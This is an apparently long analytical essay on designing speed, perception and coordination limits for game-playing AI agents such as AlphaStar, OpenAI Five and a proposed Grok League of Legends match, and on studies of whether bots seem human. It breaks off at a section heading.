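DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave average rates of 277 actions per minute (APM) for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later the company added that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure. It also conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions (commands that change the game, not repeated or idle ones) were sometimes faster than either player's.

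DeepMind nevertheless credited the wins to better decisions rather than to click rate, reaction time or the view of the whole map. To support this, it trained one agent with the full view and another that had to move a camera as people do, and found them almost equally strong. This is decent evidence that the full view mattered little, although MaNa beat an early camera version in a live game. But the comparison varied only the view, so it can't show that click rate didn't matter.

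The most careful outside analysis of AlphaStar's speed is Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). In the replay of the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar looks slower on every simple measure. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to MaNa's 615.

MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was flicking between two control groups (hotkeys that each select a set of units or buildings) without giving any orders, while AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably won it the game. To see how much idle clicking matters, Korzekwa played two matches against the game's built-in opponent, one normally and one with as many pointless actions as he could manage. His average rose from 50 APM in the first to 130 in the second, but he played about equally well in both.

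He then limited the comparison to fights. He asked StarCraft players online to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 tournament replays featuring at least one of them. He discarded replays that were too old or too similar to others, which left 15. For each player, he recorded the three fastest five-second periods, watched the replay to see whether the player was fighting, and added two to four periods of combat.

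| | APM over five seconds |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, frequent peaks | 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat, typical peaks | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest combat peak of AlphaStar in a win over MaNa | just under 500 |

AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat 14 times. After discounting idle clicks and orders to buildings, Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

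His figures also suggest that the first burst limit failed because it roughly matched human rates at an easier task. The cap of 600 APM over five seconds is close to what professionals reach outside combat, where holding down a key can produce many of the actions. AlphaStar could use the same number of actions for precisely aimed commands in battle.

Korzekwa lists several weaknesses. Online recommendations may have missed players who are both fast and precise. He judged by eye whether someone was fighting, and he isn't an expert at the game. His software sometimes placed events a few seconds away from where they occurred, which is a serious error when the periods last only five seconds. The five-second length was partly arbitrary, and the software automatically left out some actions.

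These problems affect Korzekwa's two main results differently. He looked for fast players, so his sample should overstate how fast professionals usually fight, and AlphaStar was still faster than the players in it. The 215 is much less reliable, because a larger sample, or one with slower professionals, would probably include a winner with a lower peak. But he may also have missed a faster moment in the same match, which would make the 215 too low.

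### How a capped agent can exceed its cap

In an essay widely discussed among players, Aleksi Pietikäinen claimed much higher speeds. He wrote that AlphaStar sustained more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and exceeded 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the fastest human could not sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two. Sustaining 1,000 APM for five seconds seems impossible under a cap of 600 over the same period.

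Most of the conflict probably comes from how people count actions. Vinyals explained that the cap applied to AlphaStar's own actions, and that the game's APM display counts some of these more than once. In a note on the later version of the agent, DeepMind says that one agent action combines a selection, an ability and a target, and that the game can count it as up to three actions. If that was also true in December 2018, 50 agent actions could register as 150, or 1,800 APM over five seconds, and both the cap and Pietikäinen's figures could be correct.

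The game's count is better for comparing agents with people, because a person also has to select the units, press a key and click on the target. By that count, the first burst limit allowed up to three times as many actions as it appeared to.

A counter that averages over one second will also show a much higher peak than one that averages over five. The cap's strictness depends on whether its windows slide continuously or divide the game into fixed blocks. With fixed blocks, an agent could make 50 actions at the end of one block and 50 at the start of the next, reaching 1,200 APM over five seconds without breaking either the 5-second or the 15-second cap.

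Pietikäinen also suspected that AlphaStar had learned pointless clicking from recordings of people, and that DeepMind had raised the cap to a generous level so that this habit wouldn't use up the agent's budget. Vinyals confirmed that the agents had picked up redundant clicks, but he mentioned this in their defence, since it meant that part of AlphaStar's APM was wasted too. Pietikäinen's explanation for the cap remains a guess.

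Wasted clicks don't settle much either way, because their timing matters. An agent may click pointlessly while it waits for an army and then waste nothing in the fight, where Korzekwa saw no spam clicking. An average over the whole match would hide a burst of actions in the fight, whether it counted all actions or only effective ones.

### The revised limits

In July 2019, DeepMind announced that a new version would play anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its limits. The agent had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and it could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, which is 264 APM in agent actions. Camera moves counted towards this limit.

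The revision mainly tightened the burst limit. It cut the five-second allowance by 56%, from 50 actions to 22, but reduced the maximum over a minute by only 12%, from 300 actions to 264. Short bursts are still possible, because an agent that acts on every step of the game can use its 22 actions in about one second.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how fast the agent and its human opponents played online. The table lists the agent's figure first in each pair. The last column gives the rate the player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

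| Race | Average APM | Average effective APM | Near-peak effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 |
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 |

AlphaStar made fewer actions than people with every race, but a slightly higher number of them were effective. Between 81% and 92% of its actions were effective, compared with 65% to 71% for people. Its peak rates were clearly lower, although key repeat probably inflates the highest human figures. Whether the revised agent was faster than its opponents therefore depends on whether one compares average or peak rates, and on whether ineffective actions count.

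The reaction delay had two parts. The agent's earliest response to an event on the map came about 110 milliseconds after it, close to the Model Human Processor's 105 milliseconds for Fastman's simplest reaction. The agent also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. This second delay made it slow to respond to surprises, but it was the agent's choice rather than a limit, so the agent could look again sooner if it expected trouble.

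AlphaStar had a second reference human, drawn from recorded games. Before it learned by playing against other agents, it learned to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, and later training penalised it for departing from this imitated play. The interface still allowed some things that people can't do, such as selecting any group of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent didn't seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to the influence of the human recordings. If they are right, distribution matching discouraged behaviour that the hard limits allowed.

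Under these conditions AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and its ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Garisto (2019) quotes an assessment that it was still "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". The first version had won all five of its games against MaNa, but the drop in performance doesn't show exactly how much speed mattered, because the camera, training, maps and opponents had also changed.

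### One professional's approval

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. They relied instead on TLO, who advised on the limits and approved the result. TLO writes in his statement that AlphaStar's control isn't superhuman, or "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He adds that the agent no longer catches everything when he attacks in several places at once, and that overall it feels very fair.

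TLO judged the whole agent in play, so he could notice an unfair combination of speed, precision and attention even if each stayed within its own numerical cap. Korzekwa expected professionals to find a good limit if they could watch or play against the agent while adjusting it, but was less confident in a number they had just thought up.

But what a human could theoretically achieve is a very loose standard, looser even than an extreme reference, which at least requires that somebody has done it. TLO is also an author of the paper, and his approval doesn't show whether he would have rejected a different limit, such as 15 or 30 actions per five seconds. Two other professionals praised the revised agent in DeepMind's October announcement, and one, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, credited it with "the reflexes and speed of the best pros". Such an agent would be a good match for a Grandmaster, but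 most players couldn't keep up with it.

A better procedure would have a dozen professionals play against the agent at several caps, without knowing which was in force, and say when the agent's speed felt unfair. The designer would still have to choose a cap within the range of their opinions, but everyone could see how many of the professionals disagreed with the choice.

### Players recognised the agent by its habits

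The online matches were meant to be blind, so the agent had to pass for an ordinary opponent. Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, noticed his opponent behaving oddly towards the end of a match. It lifted its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost, and dropped workers into his base to fight. After winning, he watched the replay and found that the opponent had never used a control group. As far as Korzekwa knows, nobody plays at a high level without control groups.

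Other players then published replays of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts, which also used no control groups. In the replays Korzekwa checked, the rate never exceeded 380 APM, and the peaks came outside combat. The speed was unremarkable, but the agent did not need control groups, which every strong player uses, because its interface let it select units directly. A cap on the number of actions does not address that difference.

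Most of this detection happened after the match, and its reliability is hard to judge because players who search for opponents without control groups will find only games that fit the pattern. Even so, Vinyals and colleagues ended the test of a half-trained version at 60 games, while its rating was still rising, because players had compromised its anonymity after 50. For the final version, they spread the games over several accounts.

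### Setting the limit below what winners need

Anyone who mainly wants to test an agent's decisions can justify a speed cap even if human speed has no clear boundary. Korzekwa suggests asking how low a player's actions per minute (APM) can be while the player still succeeds at the highest level. An agent held below that speed can't owe its wins to clicking faster. The exact cap then hardly matters. If winning humans need 215 APM, caps of 150 and 200 support the same conclusion.

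If the slow agent wins, its decisions were probably better than its opponent's, but if it loses, it may have decided badly or been too slow. An agent slower than any winning professional is also at a disadvantage, so this approach doesn't suit a designer who wants an even contest.

An experiment on AlphaStar shows that the loss in performance from a much lower cap can be acceptable. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different caps in a simplified setting with one map, one pairing of races and less training. They rated each agent on its wins and losses against other agents.

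| Cap, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| No cap | 1,392 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 10% | 1,145 |

Halving the cap lowered the agent's rating by only four points, while doubling it lowered the rating by 129. The researchers suggest the faster agent may have spent its training refining fights instead of learning varied strategies. Even at a tenth of the cap, or about 26 actions a minute, the agent was rated far above the strongest built-in bot in the comparison, which scored 603. None of these agents played people in this test, so the ratings don't show how a slower AlphaStar would have done against MaNa.

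Whether half the cap is below 215 APM again depends on how actions are counted. The game may count eleven agent actions in five seconds as anything from 11 to 33 actions, or 132 to 396 APM. To be reasonably sure of staying near 215 APM, a designer would have to allow only about six agent actions per five seconds, roughly a quarter of the cap. The agent limited to that level lost 121 points.

Clicking precision is also a physical advantage. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that people misclick and fail to pick out the right unit in a crowd, so an agent would still achieve more with the same number of effective actions. The limit therefore has to restrict precision as well as speed. The revised AlphaStar partly met this condition, since it aimed within the camera view less accurately than people do.

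A former semi-professional player who had ranked as a grandmaster raises another objection in the same discussion. He argues that professionals can easily click fast enough to control units one by one, as MaNa's flicking between control groups shows. In a fight, they are limited by how quickly they can work out which clicks to make, and he says this skill separates professionals from amateurs. On this view, AlphaStar's bursts were fast thinking, and a low cap handicaps the agent in the skill that StarCraft tests.

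He is probably right about much of the gap between 600 APM outside combat and 200 to 350 in combat, although careful aiming must account for some of it. But his argument changes the cap's purpose more than it refutes the case for having one. Researchers can reasonably take away the reward for quick decisions if they want to know whether an agent plans well, but not if they want to know whether it is better than people at StarCraft as people play it.

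### Delay instead of a rate cap

Another proposal from the debate leaves the click rate alone and delays everything the agent sees by 400 to 500 milliseconds. The agent would have to act on old information. In a fight, the unit it wanted to rescue might already be dead, so perfect control would pay less and planning would pay more. There would also be just one number to set. The person who proposed this was more interested in getting varied, watchable strategies than in matching people exactly, so the delay needn't have a reference human at all. (It happens to be close to Slowman's 470 milliseconds for the simplest reaction.)

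A delay limits how quickly an agent can react, but not how many things it can do at once. With no rate cap, it could give separate orders to 100 units every second, and it can predict its own units' positions half a second ahead quite well. AlphaStar's delay in the first matches already averaged 350 milliseconds, and it still fought better than MaNa. An average allows much shorter delays at critical moments, when a fixed delay of 450 milliseconds would therefore slow the agent by more than the 100-millisecond difference. A fixed delay would probably work best with a modest rate cap.

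### A token bucket

The four windows of the first AlphaStar limits are awkward to check and to choose. A token bucket, a rule that network engineers use to control traffic, sets an average-rate cap and a burst limit with only two numbers. The bucket gains r tokens per second and holds at most b. Each action costs one token, and the agent can't act when the bucket is empty. The number of actions N in any period of t seconds is then at most

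$$N(t) \le b + rt$$

The refill rate r limits the agent's average action rate over long periods, while the bucket size b limits short bursts. The agent can never save up more than b, however long it waits.

A bucket that holds 27.3 tokens and gains 4.55 per second nearly matches all four of the first AlphaStar caps. The table rounds the bucket's limits down to whole actions.

| Period | First AlphaStar caps | Token bucket |
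|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 31 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 95 |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 163 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The bucket is stricter than the original caps over one second, where they were weakest. It still allows far too many actions during a fight because it copies the caps' five-second allowance.

A limit near the slowest winner in Korzekwa's sample, 215 APM over five seconds, needs to allow about 18 actions in that time. A bucket with three tokens and a refill of three per second does this (3 + 3 × 5 = 18). It allows six actions in the first second and 183 in a minute. A bucket with eight tokens and a refill of two per second also allows 18 in five seconds, but it allows ten in the first second and only 128 in a minute. To choose between the two, the designer also needs to know how fast people are over one second and over a minute, preferably from the same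 fights.

The number of tokens an action uses can vary too. If each agent action uses one token for every action the game would count, an order with a selection, an ability and a target uses three, which settles the dispute over counting. A designer could also make a precisely aimed command use more tokens than a repeated key. With suitable token values, the same bucket would allow the agent a professional's 600 APM for routine work at its base but limit it to 200 or 300 APM in a battle.

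## Matches in other games and sports: separate limits on seeing, deciding and moving

A token bucket limits how often an agent acts, but not what it sees, how much it remembers or how long it has practised, and an agent can win a game through an advantage in any of these. In Quake III Arena and Dota 2 matches, agents kept large advantages over people after designers limited one of their abilities. The terms Elon Musk has proposed for a League of Legends match would probably also let an agent keep large advantages.

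### Seven kinds of fairness and three channels

Canaan and colleagues based their seven dimensions of fairness on common complaints about matches against machines. The table assigns each dimension to the channel it mainly concerns.

| Fairness of | What to ask | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides get the same information in the same form? | Perception |
| Output | Do both have the same actions, speed, strength and precision? | Movement |
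| Experience | Have both practised for the same time, under the same conditions? | Cognition |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same opening books and tables? | Cognition |
| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | Cognition |
| Psychology | Do fear, joy and mental fatigue affect both? | Cognition |
| Common sense | Do both know that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth having? | Cognition |

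The match is inexact in places. Canaan and colleagues put reaction speed under output, although a reaction takes time in all three channels. They also put communication between teammates under output, although it matters mainly because it changes what the teammates decide.

Five of the seven rows concern cognition, the channel that designers limit least. The machine doesn't have every advantage. In 2019 people had a strong advantage in common sense, though a modern language model that has read about thousands of games probably starts with much of the same knowledge.

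### Does a fair match need a flesh-and-blood opponent?

The claim that complete fairness would require a flesh-and-blood human follows from this list, because an agent equal to a person in every row would need human eyes and hands, a brain's energy supply, anxiety before a final, and a childhood in which it learned what traffic signs mean.

As a claim about complete equality, this is hard to dispute. But under the narrower definition of unfairness that Canaan and colleagues take from sport, a difference that doesn't affect the game doesn't make it unfair. They make this point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which needed a person to place its stones. A robot arm would not have made its matches fairer. Two human players also differ in practice, knowledge and nerve, and nobody thinks this makes their match unfair.

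A better reason for their pessimism is that it is hard to know where to stop when making a match fair. If the organisers of a chess match keep giving the human whatever the machine has, such as opening tables and spare boards for trying out moves, the human ends up playing moves chosen by the machine's algorithm. If they instead ban the machine's techniques as "mere calculations", no technique survives, because everything a computer does is calculation. The organisers have to stop somewhere in between, and the definition of fairness doesn't specify where.

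A match can still be fair enough for a stated purpose. To show that an agent didn't win through reflexes, a designer needs good limits on perception and movement, but not on the other five rows. Canaan and colleagues mainly object to the bolder inference that an agent that wins a game has human-level intelligence, and the other five rows matter a great deal for that inference.

### Capture the Flag: faster, more accurate and short-sighted

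*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams spend five minutes trying to take each other's flags, and players can tag opponents who get in the way. Each agent received the pixels of its own first-person view and operated a simulated gamepad, so its input and output were much closer to a person's than AlphaStar's were in its first matches.

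The human opponents had experience of first-person games, but in teams of two they captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The researchers also compared some physical differences between the humans and the agents.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an opponent who appears | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Tags from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

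People did better in the last row, possibly because they saw the game in finer detail and could aim in smaller steps. The first row shows that Middleman's 240 ms would be less than half the time people took to spot an opponent and respond in this game.

When Jaderberg and colleagues then reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did. A toy calculation shows why this is unsurprising. Suppose two players take turns shooting, the faster one goes first, and the first hit wins. With the accuracies in the table, the agent's chances of winning are as follows.

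| Limit on the agent | Chance that it wins the duel |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Accuracy cut to 48% | 66% |
| Reaction slowed to the human level, so either may shoot first | 68% |
| Both | 50% |

In this duel, the agent still wins about two times in three if a designer removes only one of its advantages. The real game also rewards navigation and teamwork, which limits on aiming don't affect.

The researchers didn't retrain the agents after reducing their accuracy. The test may therefore understate how well agents can play with poor aim, because an agent trained with that limit could learn to compensate, for example by fighting only at close range. Limiting an ability after training shows how much the agent relied on it. To find out how well an agent can do without the ability, researchers need to impose the limit during training.

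Practice helped people somewhat. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played against one fixed pair of agents for 12 hours. By the end they were winning only 25% of games and drawing 6.3%. The agents were no longer learning, so the testers could look for weaknesses that would stay the same, which favoured them in that respect.

### OpenAI Five: a limited reaction and unlimited attention

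OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Every player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned. Without those games, OpenAI Five still won 99.0%.

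The agent acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, which allows up to 450 APM for each hero. OpenAI also enforced a reaction time of 200 ms, according to Canaan and colleagues, who describe it as comparable to a human's in theory. Even so, the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed in 2018 that the agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

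Part of the explanation is that the delay restricted only when information arrived. At every step the agent received about 16,000 numbers covering everything its team could see, including each unit's health and position. A person has to look around the map and click on units to learn some of this. If each look takes 240 ms, checking the other nine heroes takes about 2.2 seconds, whereas the agent received fresh data on all the visible ones every 133 ms. Cancelling this advantage with a longer reaction delay would require a delay of about two seconds, and the agent could then hardly dodge anything.

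The agent didn't have to aim a mouse either, because it named an ability and a target directly. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Each copy had its own memory, but they all worked from nearly identical data. Human players who want to attack the same enemy have to agree on it, usually by talking, whereas copies of one policy are likely to make compatible choices without doing so. Canaan and colleagues quote a *Motherboard* article that compared the agent to a team "with programmable mice and telepathy".

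Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides differed in what they could see at once, but don't believe this introduced significant bias. They wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and rendering every training game as pixels would have multiplied the computing they needed. Their data also left out a few things that people can see. They may be right for some games, since AlphaStar was almost as strong with a camera as without one. But OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, clearly thought that speed had mattered. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) quotes his complaint about a machine "being able to out-reflex you over and over", although OpenAI had limited its reaction speed.

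An agent that already knows where to look and what its teammates will do seems to an opponent to have faster reflexes. Limiting how many units the agent can inspect per second would address the cause more directly than lengthening its reaction delay, which is the natural response to complaints about its speed but restricts the wrong ability. Designers could base the inspection limit on people's eye movements and clicks.

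### Movement, from stubborn joysticks to robot footballers

Sticky actions are a popular way to make Atari agents less machine-like. At each step the game ignores the agent's new command with some fixed probability p and repeats the previous action. Researchers introduced the method so that an agent could not just memorise a winning sequence. Canaan and colleagues add that it also avoids inhuman reaction speeds, which depends heavily on p. The average extra delay is

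$$\frac{p}{1-p}\ \text{steps}$$

With p at 0.25 and 60 steps per second, sticky actions add an average delay of about 6 ms, and three quarters of the commands go through immediately. To add 240 ms on average, p would have to be about 0.94, and the agent could barely steer. Sticky actions are therefore a poor substitute for a reaction delay, though they are a good way to make an agent unreliable in a human-like way.

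More physical traits matter when the player is a robot. Canaan and colleagues discuss a proposal by Peter Stone and colleagues for football between robots and people. Stone and colleagues want rules that preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots win, most people agree that they won at football. That requires limits on more than running speed. At the same speed, a 150 kg robot has twice the momentum of a 75 kg player in a collision, so a speed limit alone would give heavy robots an advantage.

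Stone and colleagues would also let robots communicate only through sounds that a human could hear. This limit is unusual because it restricts communication between agents rather than any one agent. It would have removed some of the coordination that looked like telepathy in Dota 2, but not the part that came from five players having the same policy.

### Why practice, planning and memory usually go uncapped

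Researchers usually want to find out how well an agent can decide, so limiting its decision-making seems to defeat the purpose. Canaan and colleagues argue that a designer could imitate nerves by adding errors to an agent's judgement when the stakes are high, but that this would be odd in a program meant to be the best player possible. This objection is weaker for a practice opponent, which isn't meant to be the best.

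Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing computing power in watts, but nobody can easily separate the energy a chess player uses for chess from the energy used to stay alive. Counting neurons or storage works even less well.

Practice can at least be measured in hours. OpenAI Five learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds for 180 days. If it used each frame once, this equals about 16,000 years of play if a "frame" is one of the game's 30 per second, or about 66,000 years if it is one of the agent's 7.5 decisions per second. A professional who has played ten hours a day for ten years has about 36,500 hours of practice. If OpenAI Five had been limited to that amount, it would have had to stop training after roughly 16 to 66 minutes.

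Such a cap would make the match test how quickly the agent learns rather than how well it plays. It would also arguably be unfair to the agent, since the professional came to the game with years of other experience.

A rule could limit planning by capping the number of future positions a program may examine before each move. A cap of 100 positions, for example, would be easy to enforce for a chess program. But a program with a well-trained neural network can choose strong moves without looking ahead at all, so the cap would favour programs that had learned more in training. Canaan and colleagues compare choosing moves without search to human intuition, and search to conscious reasoning.

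For memory, a designer could make the agent's record of an unseen opponent's position less precise over time, or let it track only a few opponents at once. These limits could be set from tests in which players pause and report where they think everyone is. I think this is the most promising of the three because it restricts a specific ability that researchers can measure in people during the game.

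### The League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025 Musk proposed that Grok 5, a future model from his company xAI, should play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is similar to Dota 2 and is played by two teams of five. *TLoL* (2025), a web page about playing the game with deep learning, quotes his two conditions. Grok may look at the monitor only through a camera, "seeing no more than what a person with 20/20 vision would see", and its reaction latency and click rate must be "no faster than human".

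The South Korean team T1, then world champions, accepted. A year later the match had not taken place, because the model wasn't ready. On 10 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk still described Grok 5 as a future version and predicted that it would overtake a rival model within two or three months. That left little time for a match in 2026.

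#### No faster than which human?

Musk's post doesn't specify a reference human, and news outlets interpreted it differently. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* took the limit to be the speed of a professional player. Sheep Esports took it to be average human ability, and *LoL World Champs T1 Take Up Elon Musk Offer of Match* (2025) refers to "typical human limits". The post would also allow the fastest person ever measured as the reference, since a player who matches that person is no faster than human.

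The choice of delay could decide individual fights. Suppose a spell takes 500 ms to arrive and a character needs 300 ms to step out of its path, so anyone who reacts within 200 ms escapes. An agent with a fixed delay of 240 ms would be hit every time, while one with a fixed delay of 105 ms would always escape. The invented person with a median reaction of 238 ms would escape about 13% of the time, because her reactions vary. No fixed delay can reproduce that variation, so the organisers would do better to draw each delay from a distribution measured in players.

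In *Faker有望對決馬斯克AI！「人類直覺」會是重要武器*, 楊 reports that T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, wants both sides to have the same reaction conditions, so that judgement and execution decide the match. He said that people would almost never land a spell on an AI that reacts instantly. His proposal makes the opponent the reference, which is sensible for a fair contest. But IBTimes Australia reports that Musk also sees the match as a test of progress towards artificial general intelligence. For that purpose, a typical human is the better reference, since nobody could then attribute a win to professional reflexes.

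#### What a camera leaves out

The camera condition improves on the data feed that OpenAI Five received, but 20/20 vision is a weak limit because it describes only how fine a detail someone can make out at the centre of their gaze. At a normal distance, a person with 20/20 vision can distinguish single pixels on an ordinary full-HD monitor, so a camera that records every pixel arguably complies. However, the person sees that sharply only in a patch about 2 cm across, on a screen that may be 60 cm wide. Under a strict reading of "no more than what a person would see", the agent would have the same restriction and would have to choose where to look.

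A program with human-like sight can still measure what it sees more exactly than a person can. Canaan and colleagues give the example of judging whether a target is within range of a spell, which is much easier for an agent that plays from pixels.

People partly make up for a narrow view by moving it quickly. In November 2026 the game's official esports account posted a video of Faker's screen. He changed his camera view 20 times in seven seconds, or once every 350 ms, according to *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026). Under AlphaStar's revised limit of 22 actions in five seconds, which included camera moves, looking around at this pace would use about 14 actions and leave eight for everything else. The League of Legends conditions don't specify whether a change of view counts as a click. If it does, limiting the agent to a typical click rate would also restrict what it can see.

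#### Five players or one

Musk's conditions don't mention planning, memory or communication. TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* presumes five computers and five cameras, but doesn't settle whether five separate copies of Grok would play or one system would see all five screens. At an ordinary speaking rate, a human player needs about two seconds for a five-word call to teammates. One system with five screens needs no calls, so it could obey both conditions and still coordinate faster than any human team. The rule for robot footballers would be easy to adapt to require five separate copies that may communicate only by speech at a human pace.

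The former professional player Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani doubted in 2025 that Grok could beat even a North American league team by 2026, partly because of the coordination required. Coordination may be a problem for five copies that have to talk to one another, but it is a weaker reason for doubt if one system controls the whole team.

The amount of practice is also unsettled. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Musk described Grok 5 as able to play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting". PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a *Business Insider* investigation whose sources said xAI had a team dedicated to teaching Grok League of Legends. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because "experimenting" could mean a few hundred games or several thousand years of play.

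The organisers could at least measure their chosen opponents' reaction times and click rates on the equipment they will use in the match. But the best team changes. Championat's *Bilibili Gaming выбила T1 и вышла в финал Worlds 2026 по LoL* (2026) reports that T1 lost their 2026 world championship semi-final 3–1 to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming. If the organisers had measured T1 when the team accepted the challenge, the limits would have been based on players who lost their title before Grok 5 was ready to play.

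## Judgement studies: what makes an agent look human or fair

League of Legends professionals would know that they were playing against Grok, but many developers want players not to notice a machine, or at least not to feel cheated by one. Developers can't judge this from a measured delay or click rate, so researchers have shown people a mixture of human and artificial players and asked which are which. An agent's score in such a study means little without the human players' score, because judges mistake real people for machines too.

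### BotPrize: two bots above the human average

BotPrize was an annual contest, first held in 2008, for programs ("bots") that play the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. According to *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each judge originally fought one person and one bot for ten minutes, then rated how human each seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The organisers cut weapon damage to 40% of normal to give people time to decide.

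From 2010, all the judges and bots played in the same match, and everyone carried a "judging gun". Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain the 2010 rules in *UTˆ2*. A player who correctly tagged an opponent as human or bot killed that opponent and gained 10 points, while a player who guessed wrong died and lost 10. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of judgements that tagged that player as human. Seven people took part that year, with ratings from 35% to 80%. Five of them would have missed the grand prize, which required a bot to score over 50%.

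Two bots won it in 2012. MirrorBot, by the computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2%, and UTˆ2, from the University of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9%. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) puts the average for human players at 40%. The table compares the two years, counting each player equally.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of human players | 50% | 40% |
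| Average rating of bots | 22% | 34% |
| Highest rating of a bot | 32% | 52% |

The gap between the human and bot averages shrank from 28 points to 6. Higher ratings for bots account for 12 of those 22 points, and the other 10 came from judges calling fewer people human. The players changed between the two years, so the fall in human ratings may be partly chance. If a match has as many people as bots, the 2012 averages imply that judges were right about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

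A bot that scores above real people in such a contest fits the judges' idea of a person better than the average person does. That is useful to a game developer, whose customers probably have a similar idea. But it doesn't make the bot a better model of human play, because the judges also mark down real people who play in an unusual style.

The evidence for 2012 is also thin. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports that UTˆ2's rating is based on 27 judgements and MirrorBot's on 23. That means 14 and 12 "human" verdicts, and one fewer would have put either bot below 50%. A bot whose true rate was the human average of 40% would still get at least 14 out of 27 about 14% of the time, assuming independent judgements. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the Texas team, insisted that the result was "not a fluke", and UTˆ2 had won a warm-up contest the month before.

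MirrorBot has better support because it won again in 2014, as Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva note in *Optimising Humanness*. That year the organisers combined verdicts from players in the match with those from people who watched recordings online. *AI Evaluation* (2014) cites a view that watching is the better way to assess believability. Watching lets a judge concentrate on one player, but it can't show how an agent responds to the judge's own moves.

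### Limits on aim and movement

UT^2's designers trained the bot's combat behaviour by neuroevolution, in which a program makes random changes to a population of neural networks and keeps those that perform best. The networks had to deal damage, avoid damage and avoid bumping into things. Jacob Schrum, one of the designers, told UT Austin News that a bot rewarded only for eliminating enemies will evolve perfect aim. The designers made UT^2 less accurate when it or its target moved, and when the target was far away.

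These limits applied throughout training, so the networks had to learn to fight well with imperfect aim. The designers also blocked movements they thought would look wrong, such as retreating with a wall directly behind the bot or standing still under threat at close range. While moving in combat, the bot always looked at its opponent, which made it seem focused.

UT Austin quotes Miikkulainen as saying that a network evolved to be good "also acted much like humans do", so the team didn't need to reward similarity to recordings. But the network could only choose among movements that passed filters the designers had based on their own knowledge of what players find human or bot-like. The reference human for UTˆ2's fighting was therefore imagined by the designers rather than based on measurements of aim.

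The team did use recordings outside combat. A bot stuck against a wall is easy to recognise, so UTˆ2 replayed paths that people had taken through the same level. It also stood back and watched other players, as people in the contest often did while deciding whom to tag. In an ordinary match, where nobody has a judging gun, this habit might well look suspicious.

MirrorBot instead imitated the behaviour of other players. *MirrorBot* argues that this mirroring contributed to the bot's humanness. Mirroring is a neat way to choose a reference human, because the bot takes part of its reference from whoever it meets. Beginners and experts each see habits like their own. The approach works less well for someone watching a recording, who may notice that one player keeps copying the other.

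### The same speed with different verdicts

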